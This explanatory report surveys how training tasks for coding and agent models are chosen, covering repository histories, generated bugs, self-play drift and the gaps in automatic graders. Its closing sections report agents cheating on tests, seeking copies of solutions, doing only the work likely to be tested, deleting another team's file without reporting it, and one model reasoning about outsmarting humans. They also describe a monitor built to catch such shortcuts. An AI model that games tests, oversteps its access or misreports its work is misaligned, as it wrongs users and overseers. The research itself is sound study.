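Larger groups also help, but a group of 64 rollouts takes eight times as much compute as a group of 8. The developer could also break the relevant tasks into easier steps. If that raised their pass rate to 10%, 285 of the 500 would give mixed results with groups of 8, and their share of all mixed groups would rise to more than a third. Alternatively, the developer could keep the tasks as they are and draw the relevant ones between six and seven times as often as the puzzles. That would produce equal numbers of mixed groups from each, but it would waste many rollouts.

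To reweight the pools, the developer has to know which one is relevant. A person could tell them by labeling each pool once, without reading any rollouts. The example also assumes that practice on the puzzles doesn't improve performance on the target work. If it did, it would raise the 2% pass rate, and starting with the puzzles might be faster.

### Training on real repository histories

One way to keep training tasks relevant is to take them from work that people have already done. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) were early to do this at scale in *SWE-RL*. They collected public GitHub activity from 2015 to August 2024, copied 4.6 million repositories and, after filtering, had about 11 million pull requests. From these they selected bug fixes linked to a written report of the problem. They excluded every repository that appears in their main test, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real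 GitHub problems that engineers had checked.

The policy received the problem report and the relevant files, and had to write a fix. The grader compared the text of the fix with the one the project had accepted and gave a score between 0 and 1 for similarity, or −1 for a badly formatted answer. Because the grader ran no tests, Wei and colleagues could use projects whose code is hard to run. However, a correct fix that is written differently from the accepted one can get a low score.

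The trained model, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. To get that result, the system wrote 500 candidate fixes for each problem and used tests, which the model had also written, to choose one. With a single attempt, and with the files that needed editing supplied, the comparison was:

| Model | Correctly formatted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
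| Llama 3.3 before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Trained by imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the reinforcement-learning model's gain over the original model came from learning to format an edit. Formatting doesn't explain its advantage over the imitation model, since both had mastered the format. The imitation model had learned from synthetic worked solutions to the same set of pull requests, mixed with other coding and general data. Reinforcement learning on bug fixes alone also raised the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 70.9% to 73.7% when graders ignored formatting.

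Wei and colleagues did not train a comparison model on artificial tasks, so their results show that real histories work as training material, but not that they work better than invented ones. Their most direct evidence that realism matters comes from a mistake in preparing the data. At first, they showed the model only the files that the original developer had changed, which removed a part of the developer's job: finding the right file among many. The model learned to edit every file it was shown, and could not cope when some needed no change. They fixed this by having a language model pick out related files that the developer had not changed, and adding those to each task.

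### Bugs made on purpose and by accident

Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, compared four ways of producing bugs. In two of them, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 created the bugs in working repositories. For BugInstruct, they told the agent to introduce a bug. For FeatAdd, they told it to add a feature without breaking anything, and kept the result as a bug whenever an existing test then failed, which is how programmers often cause bugs. The other two sources were the existing collections SWE-smith, which deliberately damages working code, and R2E-Gym, which undoes real changes that people made.

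Sonwane and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate 5,621 successful repairs from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. They then gave copies of it a second round of training on about 1,200 more repairs, each copy using a different source of bugs. These are the average scores on SWE-bench Verified over three runs:

| Bugs in the second round | Score |
|---|---|
| No second round | 49.87% |
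| BugInstruct (on purpose) | 49.87% |
| SWE-smith (on purpose) | 50.53% |
| R2E-Gym (undone human changes) | 50.73% |
| FeatAdd (by accident) | 51.93% |

Training on the accidental bugs scored 1.2 points higher than training on the next best source, a difference of six problems out of 500. That margin is small, and the benchmark has faults. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has since stopped using it, and that a check of 138 of its problems found substantial defects in 59.4%. When Sonwane and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, the second round of training on accidental bugs lowered the score slightly, from 41.13% to 40.40%.

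The effect of realism is also hard to separate from that of other differences between the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed only 41.4% of the FeatAdd bugs, compared with 54.6% for BugInstruct and about 65% for the two older collections. Training on the accidental bugs may have helped more because they were harder. They were also new to the model being trained, unlike further examples from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, although novelty alone gave BugInstruct no advantage.

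Training on R2E-Gym's bugs, which come from changes people made, gave results only 0.2 points better than training on SWE-smith's artificial bugs. The accidental bugs had a mix of types closer to that of human-made bugs, but each involved changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

All these comparisons used imitation. Sonwane and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs, which brought the larger model to 52.40% and the smaller one to 42.20%, but they did not run it on the other sources. The experiment therefore modestly supports using realistic tasks for imitation, but it does not show whether the same holds for reinforcement learning.

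Producing the more lifelike bugs took no extra human work beyond the idea of asking for features instead of bugs. The agent and the existing tests did the rest. The method may yield fewer bugs as agents improve, since a better agent will break fewer things when it adds a feature. Sonwane and colleagues suggest that the model being trained could then make its own bugs.

### Requests in ordinary language

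A task's wording can also make it unrealistic. In Calendar Gym, the success rate fell from about 90% to about 40% when the same tasks described calendars in ordinary language instead of giving their identifiers. The Agentic AI Foundation reports the two rates without the number of tasks or the models involved, so their precision is hard to judge. Measuring how each wording affects training would require training one copy of an agent on each version and testing both copies on ordinary requests.

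In this case the usual pass-rate rules would favour the realistic version. The tasks with identifiers have a 90% pass rate, which is above the threshold for retirement, and only 57% of groups of 8 would give mixed results. The tasks in ordinary language have a 40% pass rate, and 98% of groups would give mixed results. Selection by pass rate makes relevant tasks less likely to be chosen while they are too hard for the policy, but more likely once the policy can sometimes solve them.

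Making requests more natural does not always require people either. Zhang describes EnvFactory, a system that generates tasks and then rewrites the requests to be as indirect and ambiguous as those of real users.

### Choosing tasks by what people pay for

In the opinion piece *Your Tasks Are Not Grounded in Economic Reality*, Auriel advises task designers to start from paid work. Before building an environment for a profession, they should find out how many people do the job, how workers spend their day and which parts of the work are worth most, using sources such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Auriel would rather train a model on the part of a job worth $200 an hour than on the part worth $15.

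Such advice supplies the label missing from the two-pool example, but it is hard to follow. Auriel's $200 tasks include negotiation strategy and compliance risk assessment, and the $15 ones include data entry and reformatting documents. A program can easily check data entry, but it may take years to find out whether a negotiation strategy was right. Choosing tasks that are easy to grade automatically therefore favours the cheaper work. One person Barber and Denain interviewed said that AI companies look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", but much valuable work is not quantifiable.

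AI companies may be changing which training tasks they choose. One interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and another said these tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. If demand is shrinking for that reason, people have noticed a form of drift and moved their spending without changing the training algorithm.

Labour statistics have gaps too. They count existing jobs, so they omit unpaid work and tasks that people would delegate only if an agent made them cheap. Wages reflect a skill's scarcity as well as its usefulness. Even a careful attempt to represent the economy can overrepresent some kinds of work. OpenAI's GDPval, an evaluation with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, relied on experts with an average of 14 years' experience, but Kourabi and Patel still found it skewed towards unusually specific digital work.

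Usage records are closer to what people want from agents. Kourabi and Patel point out that Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its office software. But people stop asking for things that an agent does badly, so the records can show little demand for the skills that most need training. Companies' internal records leave out what individuals and very small firms need. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the clearest picture of economically valuable work is found inside enterprises. That may be true of the work enterprises do, but Mercor was announcing an expansion into selling to enterprises at the time.

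### Whether variety matters more than realism

Some developers try to cover so many kinds of task that the choice of any one hardly matters. *ToolGym* (2026) combines 5,571 real software tools with a program that invents further environments, including some for tools that don't exist yet. Tests in ToolGym showed that models plan well but carry out their plans less reliably. They fail more often by breaking a constraint than by misusing a tool, so a task collection built to teach the correct use of each tool would not have addressed the more common failure.

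*BugPilot* also has some evidence that variety helps. When Sonwane and colleagues trained on repairs from R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and FeatAdd together, the larger model reached 54.60% and the smaller one 45.27%. Both scored over 4 points higher than after the first round of training alone, even though one of them had gained nothing from imitating only repairs of accidental bugs. The combined set was also larger, at about 9,000 repairs, so the improvement may be due to quantity as much as variety.

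Work on synthetic environments suggests that adding variety helps only up to a point. Zhang reports that in Agent-World, one such project, average performance across four domains roughly doubled as the number of training environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off. Zhang concludes that beyond some point, which tasks developers add matters more than how many. The environment generator may instead have started to repeat itself, so that later environments added little real variety. If so, performance might keep rising for longer with a generator that draws on wider sources.

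Zhang also repeats an observation from surveys of the field that agents often learn more from simple tasks in complex environments than from complex tasks in simple ones. If so, developers could get much of the benefit of realism from features of the environment, such as other users, irrelevant files and tools that sometimes fail, and worry less about whether each objective matches somebody's job.

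High scores on generated tasks do not guarantee usefulness, however. Endless Terminals generates tasks for command-line agents and keeps only those that a strong model solves at least once in 16 attempts, which removes about half. Agents trained on the remaining tasks improved greatly on similar generated tasks, but improved little on TerminalBench 2.0, a human-made benchmark, unless they had first learned by imitation how to operate in that setting. Zhang suggests using such gaps to check the generated tasks. If an agent does well on the generated version of a skill but badly on the human-made version, the generated version is probably too simple. When developers use a benchmark this way, the people who wrote it continue to influence the choice of training tasks after they have finished it, as long as the benchmark stays out of the training set.

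## Tasks that agents write for themselves

People have the least influence over the choice of tasks when a model writes them. In proposer-solver training, the proposer invents tasks and the solver attempts them. They may be two copies of a model or one model with two sets of instructions. This is a form of self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, a technique best known from games such as Go. The rules of Go fix what counts as winning, but a proposer can set any task its environment allows. If training drifts away from useful tasks without human guidance, the drift should appear in proposer-solver training.

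### Rewarding tasks for being hard but solvable

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one language model to both propose and solve tasks, and used Python to grade the answers. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The solver sees two of these and must work out the third. When the program is missing, the solver gets a short description and several input-output pairs, and the program it writes must also work on pairs it has not seen. Because Python runs every proposed program, the system can find the correct answer without human help.

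The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. In *Absolute Zero* the reward is 1 − p, except that it is zero when p is 0. Some other systems use 1 − |2p − 1|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Reward of 1 − p | Reward that peaks at one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
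| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Neither formula measures usefulness, and the same is true of the pass-rate rules that human task builders follow. Zhao and colleagues started the method with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without one. Training still raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on human-written coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-curated questions, averaged 48.6, but it started from a different version of the base model, so the comparison is loose. When both kinds of training started from the same Llama model, training on human data did slightly better, averaging 20.5 against 19.2.

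Absolute Zero relied on people more than its name suggests. The base models had learned from human-written code, and Zhao and colleagues chose the three kinds of task. That choice seems to have mattered more than training the proposer. In a general 7-billion-parameter model, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the average score from 46.8 to 45.4, while restricting the tasks to predicting outputs lowered it to 43.3. Zhao and colleagues also give a reason for human oversight unrelated to drift. Their Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a passage about outsmarting "less intelligent humans".

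For many questions, no program can compute the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Huang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model's average on general tests rose by 3.81 points after three rounds. The method fails when the solver keeps making the same mistake. If the solver gives the right answer in 3 of 10 attempts and the same wrong answer in 5, training reinforces the wrong answer. A proposer that is rewarded most when half of the solver's attempts are marked correct would also get the maximum reward for that question.

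### Bugs that stopped resembling real ones

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) looked directly for drift. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to insert bugs into working Python functions and to repair those bugs. The model earned a reward for inserting a bug if the bug made at least one test fail and an intermediate share of its repair attempts succeeded.

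To see whether this helped with realistic bugs, they built a benchmark that keeps the programming tasks and tests the same and varies only the origin of the bug. People made some of the bugs by altering correct code and others by editing a model's faulty program. The rest are mistakes that two language models made while trying to write correct code.

Training appeared to go well by the measures inside the loop. The bugs became harder for a fixed repairer to fix, and the repairer got better at fixing bugs from a fixed writer. However, performance on the benchmark rose early and then fell, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. Critics of unguided training predict this drift, and the measures inside the loop did not detect it. The tests could confirm that a bug broke the program, but not that anyone would make such a mistake.

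Choi and colleagues corrected the drift with a pool of 900 reference bugs, a quarter from each source. They sometimes gave the repairer a reference bug instead of a generated one. They also gave the bug writer extra reward when its code changes resembled those in the pool, as measured by a separate model. Each step alone raised the average repair rate by less than two points, but together they raised it by seven. A pool of only 50 reference bugs also helped.

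They also varied who had written the reference bugs. These are the percentages of bugs repaired:

| Reference bugs | Human-written | Human-edited | Qwen's mistakes | gpt-oss's mistakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| From people only | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| From models only | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 34.4 |
| From both | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

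Choi and colleagues print the averages for the two single-source pools the other way round, but their figures for the four kinds of bug support the order shown here. Half of the benchmark consists of models' mistakes, which favours references from models, but those references also raised the scores on bugs that people had written or edited. The training loop needed a sample of realistic mistakes, and models could supply one if they made the mistakes while trying to write correct code. Sonwane and colleagues had obtained realistic bugs in a similar way, by asking an agent to add features and keeping the bugs it introduced.

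The mixed pool raised the score on purely human-written bugs by only 1.3 points, which is fewer than two bugs out of 127. Annotators had inserted these bugs on request, so they were not everyday mistakes.

### A model that guides the proposer

Reference tasks give a proposer examples of realistic work. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, instead used a model to judge whether each new task was worth practising. They worked in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They aimed to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target problems, mostly from school to undergraduate level.

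Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that already had extensive reinforcement learning in Lean, served as proposer, solver and guide. Each round had four steps:

1. For each target still unsolved, the proposer wrote one simpler problem that was meant to help with it.
2. The solver made eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checked the proofs.
3. The guide scored each new problem for its relevance to the target and for clarity.
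4. Training updated the solver on correct proofs of problems that it solved no more than half the time, and updated the proposer according to the reward for each new problem.

The proposer's reward is

reward = solve-rate term × guide term

The solve-rate term is 1 − p, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the round. For the guide term, the guide rates relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. It also marks redundancy as 1 if the problem contains assumptions that the proof does not need, and 0 otherwise. The guide term is then

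relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The maximum is 8, and any conclusion with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets zero. For problems without redundant assumptions, the rewards work out as follows:

| New problem | Solved | Solve-rate term | Guide term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the target, sprawling conclusion | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated to the target, simple conclusion | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |
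| Directly useful, simple conclusion | 3 of 8 | 0.625 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4.4 |
| Directly useful, simple conclusion | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 6.1 |

Training rescales these rewards within each round but keeps their order. With the solve-rate term alone, both unrelated problems would earn more than the useful problem that the solver proves three times in eight. The guide reverses that order. However, the rubric penalizes sprawl much more than irrelevance. A tidy but unrelated problem that the solver proves once in eight attempts earns 3.5, the same as a directly useful one that the solver proves in half of its attempts.

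### What the guide added

After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the model could prove with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues also fitted curves to their results to estimate the share of targets that each method would eventually solve. For the full method this ceiling was 67.1%, about 7% above that of the best ordinary reinforcement learning they tried. They then removed parts of the method:

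| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Targets shown to the proposer, with guide | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| Targets shown, no guide | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Targets shown, no guide, proposer never updated | Lower than both versions above, but better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No targets shown, no guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Without the guide, the proposer began to write sprawling problems. Eventually, more than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions were on average nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. Proving any one of the alternatives proves the whole statement, so adding alternatives may have let the proposer adjust the difficulty without adding useful mathematics. The solver could prove far more of these problems, but the extra practice did not help it with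 the targets.

The guide's measured benefit was nevertheless modest. The two ceilings differ by 1.6 points, and the estimate for the full method varied by 1.1 points when Bailey and colleagues refitted it to random halves of the data. Better evidence that the guide helps is that the version with it was ahead at every point in training. The guide might also matter more in longer runs, because the collapse into sprawling problems came only after about 4 million attempts. Showing the proposer the targets mattered more than the guide did. Removing only the guide left most of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning, but removing both the guide and the targets eliminated it.

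During the run, a small model did all the guiding by scoring new problems each round, and nobody had to read them. But people had chosen the solver's targets and shaped the guide's standards. Bailey and colleagues first ran a long trial, read the resulting problems for flaws, and told the guide to mark down problems that had them. They also gave no reward for proofs that used a Lean command called "try", because it often sent the solver into endless loops.

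Another failure could be fixed without judging which problems were useful. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a group-relative method like GRPO, its attempts at any one problem became nearly identical, so it tended to solve a problem either every time or never. This left the proposer with almost no reward, and self-play brought no benefit. Switching to a different update rule prevented the problem.

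### What later systems still take from people

In an environment full of apps or household objects, a proposer can easily assign an impossible task. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) solves this by making the proposer carry out a task before assigning it. In one case, the proposer explored a simulated music service, created a playlist and added four songs. The system saved the result, and the proposer described the task in a sentence. A solver passes by reaching the same final state, and earns partial credit for reaching intermediate states that the proposer marked.

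These are the success rates, in per cent, for a 30-billion-parameter model in AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and a 4-billion-parameter model in the other two environments:

| Environment | Before training | Self-play | Human-annotated tasks | Self-play, then human-annotated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 25.15 | 59.67 | 62.65 | 69.20 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 17.14 | 85.07 | 95.71 | 98.57 |
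| ScienceWorld (simple science) | 7.03 | 42.92 | 49.63 | 63.26 |

In AppWorld, self-play came within three points of training on human-annotated tasks, a gap no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. The gaps were wider in the other environments. Combining the two methods gave the best results in every environment, but that version also trained for longer than either method alone.

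Self-play in *Explorer-Zero* used no human-written tasks, but people had built the simulators and written the proposer's instructions. The instructions for AppWorld call for something "a supervisor might plausibly ask for" and describe tasks that span two apps as the most valuable kind. The reward adds 0.3 for each intermediate step and 0.3 for each app that the proposer uses, on top of a difficulty term that peaks at 1. A task with three steps across three apps therefore earns 1.8 even if the solver always fails, while a single-app task with no marked steps earns only 1.3 at ideal difficulty.

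Despite this encouragement, the share of tasks that spanned several apps fell from 27% to 18% during training. Exploration narrowed even faster in a version without the reward for intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may make the generated tasks differ from real ones. Their method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, and the live web cannot.

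Agents that search through documents can drift in other ways. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained a question writer and an answerer together without human-written questions, using the answerer's success rate to measure difficulty. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that under this kind of reward, the questions became shallow lookups. As the answerer improved, its shortest successful attempt needed only two or three searches.

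Tan and colleagues therefore rewarded the proposer according to the number of searches in the shortest successful attempt, up to 10. The number then stayed between 8 and 10. They also made the proposer build a chain of facts across several documents before writing a question, because many of its questions had needed only one document. Finally, they penalised both roles for opening too many documents per search. In a sample of late attempts that opened many documents, more than half of the extra openings were of documents the agent had already seen.

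On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult search questions, a 9-billion-parameter model answered 30.12% correctly before training, 45.18% after plain self-play and 60.24% with all three corrections. Plain self-play produced half of the gain, despite its faults. Nobody wrote training questions or demonstrated how to search, but people assembled the documents, wrote the instructions and filters, and designed each correction in response to a particular fault. Tan and colleagues thus provided a sort of continuing guidance by changing the training system rather than choosing individual tasks.

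In software repair, the main shortage can be successful attempts. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 63 groups of four attempts by a student model to fix generated bugs. All four attempts failed in 47 groups and all four passed in 3. Group-relative training compares attempts within a group, so it could learn nothing from these 79% of groups. A stronger teacher model fixed 17 of the 47 bugs at least once. In the full method, the student first imitates the teacher's reliable repairs, then practises on bugs that it sometimes fixes but the teacher fixes more often.

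This raised the student's score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 repository problems, from 27.7% to 31.7%. Self-play reached 29.1% without a teacher, and 29.9% when it used the teacher's repairs but did not choose bugs by comparing the two models. These scores varied by a little over a point between evaluations.

The teacher does not need to be better than the student overall. In a separate run, Liang and colleagues used a teacher that solved 192 of the 731 problems, while the student solved 199. On the 688 problems that all the models completed, the student solved 195 before training and 208 after, including 25 that neither model had solved before. The teacher helped because it could repair some bugs that the student could not.

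The bug writer worked from 101 real software issues, which people supplied with tests and developers' fixes. With 1,000 issues, the best SWE-bench Pro score rose from 32.0% to 33.3%, but the score on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. Both changes are small. They suggest that adding issues helped Liang and colleagues' agent repair software but did not make it more useful in general.

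### Which parts of guiding a model can do

Before these systems, Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune proposed in *OMNI* (2023) to ask a language model which tasks are worthwhile. Automatic curricula could already select tasks on which an agent was making progress, but these could include endless trivial variations of a familiar task. Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about what people find interesting or boring, so *OMNI* used one to pick out tasks that were interesting as well as learnable. In simulated worlds, its agents outperformed agents trained on random tasks or on tasks chosen only for learning progress. A 2024 successor, *OMNI-EPIC*, also used language models to write the code for new environments.

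The guide in Bailey and colleagues' system assesses something narrower than interestingness, namely whether a problem will help the solver prove a particular target. These assessments are easier to test, because the solver should prove fewer targets if the guide favours the wrong problems. No similar measure can show whether a task was truly interesting.

The Lean experiment is good evidence that a model can apply a stated standard, but there is much less evidence that a model can work out which standard is missing. Bailey and colleagues wrote their own rubric, and Tan and colleagues designed their own corrections. Neither group tested whether a model could make the same changes after reading the generated tasks. Some of this work needs little insight. For example, a program could have detected that the generated conclusions were ten times as long as the targets. Choi and colleagues' similarity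 reward makes a comparable check without anyone having to name the fault. But both checks require examples of the work the agent is supposed to do.

The guide's score is also a proxy that the proposer could learn to exploit. This did not visibly happen in Lean, where the guide's scores stayed high while the solver kept proving more targets. Bailey and colleagues still expect a fixed guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on which problems soon led to a solved target, using feedback from Lean without further human ratings.

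The models in *Absolute Zero* improved on human-written tests without any target problems, so targets are not always necessary. These models may have improved because they had done little reinforcement learning, so almost any practice in reasoning about code would have helped. The Lean model, by contrast, had already trained extensively, and arbitrary new theorems no longer helped it solve the remaining targets. If this explanation is right, agents need targets only later in training.

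Providing targets can take much less work than supervising practice. The Lean targets came from an existing collection, and the same set lasted for the whole run. A software company could use its list of unresolved user requests and let a program update it, without anyone reviewing the tasks the agent invents. But the guide in Lean only had to judge which problems were worth practising, because Lean checked whether each proof was correct. For a user's request, a model or a person would also have to judge whether the finished work was good.

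## What automatic graders leave out

The usual check on finished software is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. For a bug-fixing task taken from a real repository, the grader usually runs the tests the project's developers wrote for the original fix, and the agent passes only if all of them succeed.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked an agent to write a function that cuts a section out of a string without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The project had 26 tests for this function, including one that checks that the first three characters of "hello" come out as "hel". Both the human developer's version and the agent's go through the whole string, but the agent's also stores the position of every boundary in a list, which takes extra memory on long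 strings. The tests check only the function's output. They don't cover memory use, readability, documentation, fit with the rest of the codebase, or any requirement nobody wrote a test for.

### Patches that pass the tests

In August 2025, METR compared test results with human review on 18 tasks of this kind, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts, each at a different task, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. These are the shares of reviewed attempts with each problem:

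| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

Attempts that passed usually had working code, but they were hardly better in other respects. Four attempts are too few to measure this precisely, but if the pattern is general, rewarding test passes alone won't teach an agent to document its work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, about a third of the time the whole task originally took.

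Some of these gaps are easy to close. Programs already check formatting and type errors and can measure how much of a project's code its tests run, so developers could add those checks to the grader without involving a reviewer. Documentation and readability are harder to check, because a program can detect whether a comment exists but not whether it helps anyone.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects. They reviewed patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the 296 AI patches, and 265 of these had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

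METR treated that 68% as a score of 100%, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 points lower under review than under the tests. Some patches were rejected for poor style, but others broke different code or did not solve the problem.

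If training drifts, this gap should widen as developers train agents harder. METR found that scores under review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR counted only models that were the best available at release. There was also movement the other way between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

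METR doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also prevent many of the faults. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault that all four passing attempts in the earlier study shared.

Tests can also reject good work. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so a correct solution with a different design may fail. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked, but those came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for such tests.

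### Aiming at the likely tests

An agent may also do only the work it expects somebody to test. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (Fu, 2026) describes this habit in large agents that Fu was training and evaluating. The agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy ones itself, and stops as soon as they pass. Given office work, it guesses roughly what the user expects and hands over something barely adequate after very few steps. Fu found that forcing the agent to continue, or giving it better examples to imitate, helped a lot.

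Pass-or-fail rewards can encourage incomplete work even when the grader has no loophole. Suppose a request has ten requirements, the hidden tests cover three of them, and an agent that does only those three passes 90% of the time. If each further requirement carries a 1% risk of breaking something tested, an agent that does all ten passes only 84% of the time, so training favours the less complete work. But the agent gains from skipping requirements only if it guesses correctly which ones are tested. If the grader picks three requirements at random for every attempt, an agent that does only three will choose the right ones about once in 120 attempts.

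Fu distinguishes the habit from reward hacking because the agent doesn't alter the tests or fake a result. It is closer to drift, as the agent shifts its effort towards what it expects the grader to check. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research call the wider tendency reward seeking.

It is still unclear why coding agents stop early. Fu suspects that agents can tell when they are probably being evaluated, and cites an OpenAI training run aimed only at capability. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, which are closer to coding tasks, the share stayed at zero. The run is therefore weak evidence that such awareness makes coding agents stop early.

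### How often agents cheat

Outright cheating is easier to count. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its measures is how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, calculated by averaging the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

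The rates below come from Gray Swan, with those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash as reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
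| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

This is reward hacking rather than drift, because an agent that honestly did only what its tests required could get a perfect score here even if nobody had a use for its work. Results vary widely even among Google's own models, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train an agent and that reinforcement learning doesn't make it inevitable.

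### Harder tests and a monitor

One fix is to make tests harder to cheat on. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, rebuild the program from its source code instead of using a finished file left by the agent. For tasks about speed, they generate new inputs at grading time, so stored answers are useless. An attempt gets zero if fewer tests run than expected. These measures protect the existing checks but don't add any for readability or documentation.

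In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, tried to remove bad tasks before training. It found that some tasks taken from GitHub referred to private chats and some tests expected a spelling mistake in the output. The team had a model explore each repository and judge whether the task description was clear and whether the tests matched it.

The team compared these judgements with human labels, using a score out of 100 that counts both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 91 to 95 on clarity but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched. Training on the tasks it approved improved results on two versions of SWE-bench and made little difference on a third. Tasks that an agent never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so developers who discard them also remove many bad tests.

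Even when the tasks were good, how the agent arrived at a passing patch remained a problem. The team had removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off internet access where a task did not need it. With these safeguards in place, runs in which the agent interfered with the tests passed less often than average, but runs in which it looked for a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

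The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor to the training loop. It records the commands an agent runs, the sites it visits and the files it edits, and penalises runs that match a list of known shortcuts. After each stage of training, another model reads a sample of recent runs and adds any new shortcuts to the list. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Outcome | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
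|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor scores almost eight points higher on the tests, but more than two fifths of its passes involved a shortcut. The monitored model's improvement came from watching how the agent worked, not from better tests.

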